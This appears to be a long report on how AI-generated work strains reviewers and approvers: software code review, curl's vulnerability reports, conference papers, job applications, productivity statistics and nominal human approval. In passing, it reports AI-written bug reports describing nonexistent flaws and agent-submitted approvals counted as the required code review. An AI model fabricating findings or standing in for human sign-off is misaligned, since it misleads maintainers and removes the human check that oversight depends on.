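A firm can't easily fix the bottleneck by hiring, because reviewers need to know the code. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 83% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code, according to Woodruff. New employees can start submitting agent-written changes in their first week but may need months before they can judge other people's changes. This is also a reason behind Brooks's law, since the people who have to train newcomers often have the longest review queues.

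Xu and colleagues (2025) found this shift among volunteers who maintain open-source software. After GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, became available, experienced developers reviewed more code and wrote less of their own. If their own code would have been better than the code they now review, a project can gain contributions and still lose some of its most valuable work.

Firms may give senior staff more to review after AI-generated code causes problems. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated changes had caused outages and that the company now requires senior approval for all AI-generated code. This is one account from 21 interviews, so we can't tell from it how common such rules are. But if half of a firm's code comes from AI and only a fifth of its engineers are senior, a rule like this would require that fifth to review half of the firm's code.

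The load can also grow because a manager asks for more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated reviews overtook human ones. The share of changes the company accepted and the share it later reversed both held steady. This is somewhat reassuring, but a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem with it.

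Code is harder to review if its author can't explain it. Scientific American reports that junior developers who rely too much on AI might find it harder to understand and finish the code they have generated. The reviewer may then have to work out what the code does and finish it.

Authors who use agents also become reviewers. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which takes its headline from a description of this work, reports that 80% of delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude models come from agents waiting for a person to respond. It also reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The extra meeting time could have many causes at a fast-growing company, but an agent waiting for an answer clearly needs someone's attention.

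### Evidence that points the other way

AI can also reduce the time developers spend coordinating. Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) found that Copilot shifted developers' work from project management towards coding. A developer who can ask an AI system how unfamiliar code works doesn't need to interrupt a colleague, which saves time for both. Developers who can solve a problem alone may also have less to plan and discuss.

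Song and colleagues (2024) found that projects took longer to integrate contributions when developers used Copilot. The two findings are compatible because working hours can fall while waits get longer.

Both studies examined Copilot when it mainly helped developers write their own code, so they are a better guide to assistants than to agents. Chen and Stratton's estimates deserve more weight for agents, and they show that review labour increased. But developers may also ask each other fewer questions, so review figures alone probably overstate the total increase in coordination overhead.

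*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, pull requests written by agents were accepted faster than those written by people in every month of the study. This is consistent with the longer reviews at Jellyfish's customers. Many public projects belong to a single person, who can accept an agent's change within seconds, and agents' changes were also more likely to receive no review. A firm that looks only at the average time to acceptance could mistake missing reviews for fast ones.

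At the other extreme, Faros AI, which sells analytics for software teams, reported that the median time in review rose by 441.5%, nine times the increase in Chen and Stratton's August version. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Faros compared the period when each organisation used AI least with the period when it used AI most, across 22,000 developers. Like ActivTrak's email figures, the Faros figure has no comparison group, so the Jellyfish figures are a better basis for planning.

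Automated testing, like review, can be a bottleneck. Most teams test a change before it joins the main branch, the version of the program that everyone shares. CircleCI, which sells a service for running these tests, analysed 28 million runs. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that overall throughput rose by 59%, but the median team's throughput on the main branch fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A change that fails its tests may never reach a reviewer, and hiring more reviewers won't help, because the author or the agent has to fix the change first.

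A team can find out which problem it has by dividing the time its recent pull requests took into four parts: the wait for tests to pass, the wait for a reviewer to start, the review itself, and the author's corrections. If most of the delay comes before the first review, the team is short of reviewers' attention. If it comes from repeated corrections, authors are submitting work too early.

### What carries over to reports, legal files and analyses

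Other professions may soon face similar volumes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose employees have unusually easy access to its tools. The figure also includes everything the AI systems wrote, much of which nobody else may have needed to read, so it doesn't mean that a senior lawyer has 13 times as many pages to approve.

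Review bottlenecks follow the same arithmetic wherever one person has to approve another's work. Suppose a legal department drafts 40 contracts a month. A senior lawyer spends half an hour reviewing each, and one in ten needs a second review of the same length, so reviewing takes 22 hours. With AI, the department drafts 52 contracts. The lawyer trusts these drafts less and spends 36 minutes on each review, and one in five needs a second, so reviewing now takes more than 37 hours. The number of contracts has risen by 30% but the review load by 70%, because the increases in contracts, time per review and second reviews multiply.

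Knowledge of the material matters in law at least as much as in software. A lawyer who negotiated the previous contract with a supplier will notice a missing clause sooner than a colleague who has never dealt with that supplier. Adding junior reviewers may therefore do little to shorten the senior lawyer's queue, especially if they send every doubtful case to the senior lawyer.

The percentages from software don't carry over to other kinds of work. A developer can run thousands of automated tests in a few minutes that catch some mistakes before a colleague reviews the code. There is no comparable test for whether a contract protects the client or an analysis answers the right question. Code review tools also show only the lines that have changed, while a newly generated report can differ from the last one on every page. And a team can often reverse a faulty software change the same day, but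 can't withdraw a contract that both sides have signed. These differences make checking slower or mistakes more harmful.

Office work also has fewer compulsory approvals. At many software firms, someone must approve a pull request before it can be merged, so too much work produces a visible queue. Work based on a report can go ahead even if half of the report's recipients never open it. An overloaded department may therefore have no queue, only more documents that people have ignored or trusted without checking. A manager who sees no delay can't conclude that readers are keeping up.

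To get the kind of evidence software teams have, a department would have to keep its own records for a few weeks. For each document, it could note when the document arrived, when the reviewer started, how many minutes the reviewer spent, whether the document went back to the author and when it was approved. The minutes are worth recording because even software records leave them out. In the contract example, the department would see from them that the senior lawyer needs 15 more hours a month, even if the authors save far more than that on drafting.

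## Handle submissions from outside: bug reports, research papers and applications

The senior lawyer in the contract example can ask colleagues for better drafts, and anyone who keeps sending poor ones will eventually face criticism. An organisation has much less influence over outsiders who send it bug reports, research papers or job applications. They may never write again and often lose nothing if their work is poor. The organisation still has to look at everything, because it can't tell in advance which submissions matter.

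Outside submissions used to be manageable because submitting took effort. To report a security flaw, someone had to study the code, work out what could go wrong and explain it, and few people did this without a good reason. With AI, someone can send a convincing report about code they have never read.

### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers put the number of copies in the world's phones, cars, televisions and other devices at perhaps thirty billion, so a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers could exploit, can affect a great many people. From 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Daniel Stenberg founded curl and is still one of its lead developers.

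By then, about a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", plausible AI-generated text about flaws that did not exist. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and three hours examining each report, so a single report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could use up all of it.

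The average award was about $1,100, so a report with a 5% chance of being genuine was worth about $55 to its sender. If the team spent 3.5 person-hours on each report, it needed 70 person-hours to find one genuine vulnerability among twenty reports.

The project tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the project added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. It banned users, but they opened new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project announced the end of the bounty in January 2026 and stopped paying on 1 February.

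At first, fewer reports arrived, though some were still slop, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February 2026. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a website for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. It moved back on 1 March, still without a bounty, and the reports were much better from then on. By April, the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15%, and the number of reports had roughly doubled since 2025, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *High-Quality Chaos*.

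Ending the bounty may have deterred people who only wanted the money, but better AI models probably explain more of the improvement. Slop still arrived in February, after the bounty had ended. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, and a change to curl's payments would hardly have affected those projects.

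### Better reports, more work

In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). On one Thursday, 18 arrived within 24 hours; two years earlier, the team had received that many in two months (Stenberg, email, 18 May 2026).

In early 2025, the team received two reports a week, each with a 5% chance of being genuine, so it found about one vulnerability to fix every ten weeks. It now receives seven a week, each with a 15% chance, and finds about one every week. If checking a report still takes three and a half hours in total, the team's checking time has risen from 7 hours a week to about 25, but its checking time per genuine vulnerability has fallen by two-thirds, to about 23 hours. By the second measure AI has made the reports more useful, but the extra hours each week still leave the team much worse off.

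Each genuine report also creates more work than a bad one. The team can close a bad report once it finds the error in it, but a genuine one requires the team to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation for users. Stenberg had already been working 50-hour weeks. He was now working more than ever and worried about the rest of the team.

The project then accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) had announced in June. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected features. No emergency came up, but Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

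The team expected a flood of reports when it reopened on 3 August. If everyone had held on to them, more than 30 would have been waiting. Only seven arrived in the first week, and one of them was genuine, according to Stenberg's emails from August 2026. Some senders may have lost interest, and others may have found something and never come back to report it.

By October, Stenberg was again writing about an "avalanche" that had brought the main developers to the brink of what they could handle. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. In recent years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of reports described nothing above medium severity. Each report still takes as much work, but more people can share that work. However, attackers can also read about a flaw before users receive the fix.

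Some of the reports that maintainers must check now come from AI companies. Curl had asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and in November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from the service at once. The developers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this minor.

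AI-generated reports can be too valuable for curl to ignore, though many people have told the project to ignore them. In September, the same Anthropic service helped find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. In rare circumstances, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, and the project brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

### More papers than reviewers can read closely

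Scientific conferences also have to review submissions from strangers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, received 19,525 papers for 2026, up 68% from 11,603 for 2025. According to ICLR's fact sheet, the number of reviewers rose only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. Papers per reviewer therefore rose 42%.

Other conferences in the field are about as large. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AAAI received more than 23,000 submissions for 2026, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026).

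AI is only part of the reason. ICLR points out that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute much to a paper. A field with many newcomers would have run short of experienced reviewers even without AI. But AI now lets people who don't understand a subject produce something that looks like a paper about it. As competition for jobs grows, many established researchers also feel pressure to use AI to write more papers.

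AI has also given organisers a new kind of error to look for. Many papers sent to ICLR cited publications that did not exist, an error that an author can introduce in seconds without noticing. Software could flag suspicious references, but it also flagged genuine ones, such as a foreign paper whose title the authors had translated. At least three people therefore looked at every flagged paper, according to ICLR (2026).

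### Who loses when readers rely on reputation

In the model of readers' attention described earlier, Kuhle assumes that readers ignore, check or trust a paper depending on how likely its author is to be right. The same model explains how many papers authors write:

papers per author = (benefit of having written a paper + benefit of readers using it × chance that they use it) ÷ cost of writing.

The first benefit doesn't depend on readers, because a longer list of publications can help someone get a job even if nobody reads the papers. Authors whom everyone ignores therefore have a reason to keep writing. The chance that readers use a paper is zero if they ignore its author, one if they trust the author, and equal to the author's chance of being right if they check.

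The table below assumes, as Kuhle's illustration does, that both benefits are equal and that authors are spread evenly from never right to always right. As in the earlier example, it also assumes that a wrong paper does twice as much damage as a correct one does good. It shows what happens if writing becomes about five times as easy, which is enough to double the cost of the attention a check uses, from 0.3 to 0.6.

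| | Ignored papers | Checked papers | Trusted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 59% | 20% |
| After | 44% | 12% | 44% |

There are now almost five times as many papers, but readers still check the same number as before. They used to check every paper by a newcomer who is right half the time and by an established author who is right 80% of the time. Now they don't read the newcomer's papers, and they use all of the established author's papers without checking them. This benefits the established author, but readers are no longer protected from the fifth of those papers that are wrong.

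Referees treated reputation this way in an experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites. When a paper listed only its Nobel prize-winning co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% when it listed no author and 65% when it listed only the junior co-author. The experiment doesn't show that a famous name helps more when there are more submissions.

The model fits conferences such as ICLR less well, because their reviewers don't see the authors' names. The organisers have to find reviewers for nearly every paper, whoever wrote it. In 2026, about 18,000 people wrote more than 76,000 reviews for ICLR, or about four each. Overload there is more likely to tire reviewers, or lead them to let AI write their reviews, than to leave papers unopened. The model also takes reputations as given, but a newcomer can earn one by working with an established researcher.

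Some institutions now turn papers away without reading them. In October 2025, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Kuhle considers this a loss, because the site used to give readers access to work that reviewers might wrongly reject.

### Job applications that no longer tell employers much

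Employers have lost information in a similar way. In their hiring study, Galdin and Silbert examined applications on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short projects with a written proposal. They used an AI model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the project. Employers were willing to pay noticeably more for freelancers with well-tailored proposals before AI writing tools became common, but not afterwards.

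Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market to estimate how this affects who gets hired. In a simulation where written proposals revealed nothing about ability, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation covers an extreme case on one website, so these figures don't measure what has happened to hiring in general.

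Some of the applicants who gain from AI are good at the job but bad at writing, so a tailored cover letter was always an unfair test of them. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* found that after a freelance website introduced an AI tool for cover letters, the link between well-tailored letters and replies from employers weakened by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories. A capable person with no history on the site is then in the same position as an unknown author in Kuhle's model.

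### What each response stops, and whom it shuts out

Organisations can limit submissions in several ways, and all of them turn away some people with something worthwhile to send.

| Response | What it mainly stops | Honest senders it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | People who send a great deal | Newcomers with several good submissions |
| Fee or deposit | People who know their work is weak | Anyone who can't easily pay |
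| Disclosure of AI use, or a ban | Careless senders who tell the truth | People who use AI well and admit it |
| Identity or reputation check | Banned senders who return under a new name | Newcomers and people who need a pseudonym |
| Closing the channel | Everything | Everyone, including those with urgent news |
| Evidence that the receiver can test | Claims the sender never tested | People who noticed a problem but can't demonstrate it |

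For its 2027 conference, ICLR will limit each person to 20 papers, of which only one may have no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR says about 20% of its 2026 submissions, or some 3,900, had no qualified author. About 40% of those, or 1,560, had authors who submitted more than one such paper. Because these authors could each have kept one, the second limit would have removed less than 8% of all submissions, far too few to reverse a rise of 68%. ICLR expects more such papers for 2027, so the limit may matter more then.

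The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people, since under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. It mainly prevents extreme cases, such as someone using AI to submit a hundred papers.

Among fully reviewed papers, those with no qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted about half as often as those with an author on the programme committee, but ICLR says many of the papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent. It acknowledges that the rule may hurt experienced researchers from other fields and junior ones with a backlog of good papers. Newcomers could also get around it by adding a qualified reviewer as an author who did none of the work. ICML, another machine learning conference, instead treats an author's other submissions on a related topic as earlier work, so splitting one result into five papers no longer makes each look new.

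A deposit would work much like the sum at risk that Loder and colleagues proposed for messages from strangers. For a curl report with a 5% chance of a $1,100 award, a deposit of $58, returned only if the vulnerability was genuine, would have cancelled the sender's expected gain. But it would deter only people who know how weak their report is. Stenberg thought many senders of worthless reports believed they were helping, so they would have expected their money back. He also thought a fee would seem hostile in an open project, and curl had no system for collecting one.

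*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a tax on the volume of AI-generated content. In the paper's model, each extra piece of content makes good work harder to find. If this crowding is mild, more AI content keeps making people better off overall. The extra content eventually does more harm than good only if the crowding is severe. Charging for submissions is therefore hard to justify where the people who receive them are coping.

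Disclosure has become less informative as AI use has spread. According to Stenberg, all of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before November involved AI, so truthful disclosure would no longer separate good reports from bad ones. A ban is hard to enforce because software for detecting AI-written text makes too many mistakes. NeurIPS (2026) nevertheless requires position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written. This rule may put honest authors who write poorly in English at a disadvantage to dishonest authors who ignore it.

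Curl would have lost many good reports if it had screened reporters by reputation, because most have never sent the project anything before and many use pseudonyms. HackerOne lowers users' scores when a project rejects their reports, but someone with a new account has no score to protect. ICLR uses reputation without excluding newcomers. It publishes authors' names after review, even for rejected papers, so they have some reason not to submit work that would embarrass them.

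Few organisations could copy curl's month off. curl's paying customers still had support during July, and other users could wait for most fixes. A court or a benefits office usually has to accept what people send it, and a month's delay can seriously harm someone who has lost their income. Public bodies are also less able to charge fees or limit submissions where people have a right to apply or complain.

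An organisation could instead try to review faster, but this may attract more submissions. Xu and colleagues studied open-source projects on GitHub that began using an AI reviewer. Pull requests rose sharply at first, and so did the human maintainers' workload. Pull requests from people later fell, but the increase from automated accounts lasted.

Asking for evidence seems to shut out fewer honest senders than most of these measures. Stenberg asks reporters to include a small program that triggers the flaw, and to begin with a short paragraph in their own words about the problem and the harm it could do. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. An AI system can write the paragraph, but the program is harder to fake because the developers can run it. Reporters who could not have written such a program before can now get one from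 an AI system with a prompt or two.

Such a test can show that a problem exists but not that it matters. Anthropic's 45 reports came with programs of this kind, and nearly all the reports described real problems, but the developers still had to identify the five that were vulnerabilities. Reviewers of research papers face the same difficulty, since code and data can help them check a result but not judge its importance.

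## Check whether the gain reaches the firm and the economy

Finished work per paid hour reflects every saving and delay from AI, whoever it affects. A firm that instead adds up the time its authors, readers and reviewers save or lose because of AI can leave people out, and it often has to guess. Measuring only the hours spent per report would also miss that curl's maintainers, who received better reports with AI, had less time for new features.

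Suppose a benefits office has 50 caseworkers who each work 35 hours a week. Together they close 700 claims a week, or one for every 2.5 hours of work. The office buys an AI tool, and the caseworkers say it saves each of them four hours a week, or 200 hours in total. If they spent all of that time on claims at the new pace, they would close about 790 a week, but they close 720. The 20 extra claims take about 44 of the 200 hours, so the pass-through is 22%. The other 156 hours may have gone into reading, checking or other work, or the caseworkers may never have saved them.

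The office should count only claims that stay closed and divide them by the hours of everyone involved, including the staff who handle complaints. It should also compare claims of similar difficulty, since a month of easy ones would look like a gain. A business can use revenue per hour, but prices can distort it. If a translation firm does the same work in half the hours and halves its prices, its revenue per hour stays the same even though its customers pay half as much. The firm should therefore also count translated pages.

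### Comparing teams that adopt at different dates

The office might have closed more claims even without AI. An organisation with several offices can check this by introducing the tool on different dates and comparing offices that have it with those that don't have it yet, as Chen and Stratton did with software firms.

Offices that started using the tool earlier make a poor baseline for those that start later. Suppose the tool raises an office's output by about 1% a month for its first year. If one office starts in January and another in July, both improve at the same rate from July to December, so comparing their growth would show no effect. Comparing the July office with one that doesn't start until the following year would show the full gain.

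The order in which offices get AI is best chosen at random, because the offices most eager to use it may already perform best. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers who used AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but that this whole difference existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

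Assigning offices at random doesn't prevent one from affecting another, for example by sending it longer documents. The organisation should therefore choose offices that exchange little work, and also track its total output.

### What Danish payroll records show

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and non-users since November 2022.

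An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated the average time saved at about 3%, or a little over an hour a week. In the March 2026 version, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Checking the quality of AI output or its compliance with rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. These figures suggest that at most about 6% of users had new checking duties, though others may have done more checking within their existing tasks. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

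Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots' effect on pay and recorded hours was close to zero two years after ChatGPT's launch, and they can rule out an average change of more than 2% in either. They also found no effect on the pay of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one, but too few did so to change the average.

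These results are weak evidence about output, though they are often read as showing that AI does not raise productivity. The Danish records would show no change for someone who finishes 10% more work in the same contracted hours for the same salary. The researchers had no data on firms' revenue after 2022, so they could not test whether firms produced more. Their results do make it unlikely that employers had turned the saved time into shorter hours, fewer staff or higher pay by the end of 2024, when coding agents were still rare.

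### What executives and central banks report

Executives see more of a firm's results than any one worker does, and most report little change from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The responses date from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

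More recently, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Report of 5 November 2026 found that British firms think AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The Bank translates this into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year since early 2024. An average of 0.5% is possible even if nine firms in ten saw no effect and the tenth gained about 5%.

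American executives were somewhat more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 of them for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found gains that varied by sector. They also found a "productivity paradox", which they think probably reflects a delay before the gains reach revenue.

Workers report much larger gains than firms do. *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, 2026) presents results from the European Central Bank's survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries. The median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time, but only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, according to Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough saving of 3.8% across all workers. The bank's economists think these gains may already be partly visible in the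 euro area's productivity figures, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026).

Comparisons of firms in Europe disagree. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro area firms that found no significant overall difference in productivity between those that used AI and those that didn't, although technology firms that used it reported higher productivity. NeuronFeed cites a European Investment Bank study of over 12,000 firms that found a 4% gain. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for an association of chambers of commerce, also found a positive link, strongest for image recognition and process automation, which don't usually produce long reports for colleagues to read. More productive firms also tend to adopt AI sooner, so some of these differences may have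 existed before the firms adopted it.

US productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but the official release included no explanation, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An AI contribution as small as the British one would be impossible to detect in figures that vary this much. But Imas argued in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that revised American data were starting to show a gain from AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is more sceptical. He found that revenue per worker has been flat at large listed American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms, as Peck (2026) reports in *Companies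 still don't quite know what to do with AI*.

### Why task gains and totals differ

Gains in controlled trials are much larger than any of these totals. In *AI and jobs*, a research review, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. But these gains apply only to the tasks tested, and more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined ones. Suppose AI saves a quarter of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of the working week, and half of all workers use it. The total saving is then 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.25% of working time. Most of the apparent gap between trials and totals therefore comes from averaging gains on particular tasks over all work.

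We still need to explain why workers say they save 3.8% while firms say they gain 0.5%. Coordination overhead is one possible reason. In June 2026, 56% of AI users in the European Central Bank's survey said they completed more work with it. The rest most often blamed the time they needed to check and correct AI output, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Most of this is probably workers checking their own drafts. The survey also didn't ask how long the checking took, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026).

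Another possibility is that firms have yet to reorganise around AI. Suppose 100 people make 100 products a week, and then five of them spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Weekly output falls to 95, and measured productivity drops 5% because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. If the 100 people later make 110 products a week, measured productivity ends up 10% above where it began. Economists call this dip and later rise a productivity J-curve. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be in the dip, since 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into existing work.

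Many firms may also use AI too little for it to matter. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that its use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Light use would explain small total gains, but it explains less of the gap between workers' gains and firms' gains, because light users should also report small savings.

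Workers could also take the gain as free time or put it into better work. Few of the Danish users said they took more breaks, so free time is unlikely to be the main reason unless people are reluctant to admit it. Better work is a more likely reason, since 47% of the European users said AI improved their work. A clearer letter helps a claimant but doesn't increase the number of claims closed.

The remaining explanation is poor measurement. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If the median European user really saves one hour a week instead of three, the total falls from 3.8% to about 1.3%, which removes three-quarters of the gap. Firms' estimates could be wrong too, since an executive may not notice a gain of 1%.

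Several of these causes can operate at once, but each should leave different traces in a firm's records.

| Main cause | What the firm's records should show |
|---|---|
| Coordination overhead | Hours of reading, reviewing and repair rise with the amount of AI-assisted work and stay high as teams gain experience |
| Slow reorganisation | Hours of training and redesign are high at first and then fall, while output per hour rises, starting with the earliest adopters |
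| Shallow use | Output per hour rises in teams that use AI for much of their work and hardly changes in the others |
| Free time or better quality | Review hours and output stay level, while breaks get longer or complaints and errors fall |
| Poor measurement | Timed tasks show smaller savings than workers report, or finished cases per hour rise while revenue per hour doesn't |

Overhead and reorganisation are the easiest to confuse, because both create extra work soon after a firm adopts AI. A firm can tell them apart by following its earliest adopters for a year or two. If their review hours per finished case stay high, better training and new procedures have not solved the problem.

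### How much of the gap is coordination overhead

No study has measured this share directly, but the workslop survey allows a rough estimate for office work. Respondents' answers imply that the average worker spends about 18 minutes a week dealing with workslop, or about three minutes if only the extra time counts. That is 0.8% or 0.1% of a 39-hour week. Workslop would therefore account for between 4% and 23% of the 3.3-percentage-point gap between 3.8% and 0.5%.

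These numbers come from different countries. They also leave out the time people spend reading and approving sound work, so the true share could be higher. But AI also removes some coordination, as the Copilot trial found for email, so the net share could be lower than 4%.

The case for overhead is much stronger in software, where review labour rose and the number of completed tasks grew far less than the amount of code. Overhead may well be the main reason gains get lost there, and probably also in other teams where someone has to approve every piece of work. For the economy as a whole, the evidence doesn't show that overhead causes most of the gap, and overestimated time savings could explain more of it. The European Central Bank could narrow the range considerably by asking its 20,000 respondents how many hours they spent last week reading, checking and repairing other people's AI-assisted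 work, and how many they would have spent on the same work without AI.

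## Test whether human review is a real decision

The benefits office in the earlier example closed 720 claims a week with AI instead of 700. It could also have reached 720 if its caseworkers had stopped reading claims and accepted whatever the AI tool recommended. Counting only the claims that stay closed would reveal some of the resulting mistakes, but not the wrongly rejected claimants who never appealed. An employer satisfied with its hours and output therefore still has to check whether its staff are judging the AI's recommendations or just accepting them.

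A common worry is that people now supervise more and decide less, and software developers do describe a move towards supervision. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers at two points in time, found that the balance of their work had shifted from creating code to verifying it, with no clear increase in reviewing. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), engineers said they put more effort into verifying and justifying AI output because they were still accountable for it.

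People who spend more time supervising can still make real decisions. A newspaper editor who reads ten articles and rejects three makes plenty of decisions without writing anything. The editor's review stops being a real decision only if they approve all ten articles unread or can't reject any of them.

### What an approval on record leaves out

Suppose three of the people who received the supplier plan approve it, and the firm records their approvals identically. Ana approves it without opening the file. Ben reads all twenty pages, but the department has already signed the new contract, so an objection would change nothing. Chloe reads the plan, checks the prices and would have stopped it if they had been wrong.

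Ana's approval is a nominal review, meaning an approval recorded without anyone examining the work. Ben examined the plan, but only Chloe made a decision.

Ben could not refuse because the plan reached him too late. Other reviewers lack the authority to refuse, or would lose something by refusing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who oversees AI output should also benefit from its approval. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of claims closed can send one back, but loses money by doing so.

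An approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that at one startup, 71 of the 263 code merges (27%) that met the approval rule relied only on an approval submitted by a coding agent.

### What the records of public software projects show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% only human reviewers and 31% both. About 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human reviewer.

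These figures don't show that people neglect changes because AI wrote them. For a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues looked at projects with both agent-written and human-written changes in their sample. The table shows what share of all the changes in these projects received each kind of review.

| Recorded review | Agent-written changes (9,616) | Human-written changes (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
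| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and humans | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Agent-written changes were slightly more likely to receive a review than human-written ones. People took part in 30.1% of cases for agent-written changes and 30.8% for human-written ones. In the projects outside this comparison, 74% of agent-written changes had no recorded review, so the 61% figure depends heavily on which projects are in the sample.

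In these reviews, about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included detailed criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Some people may therefore have commented without examining the code.

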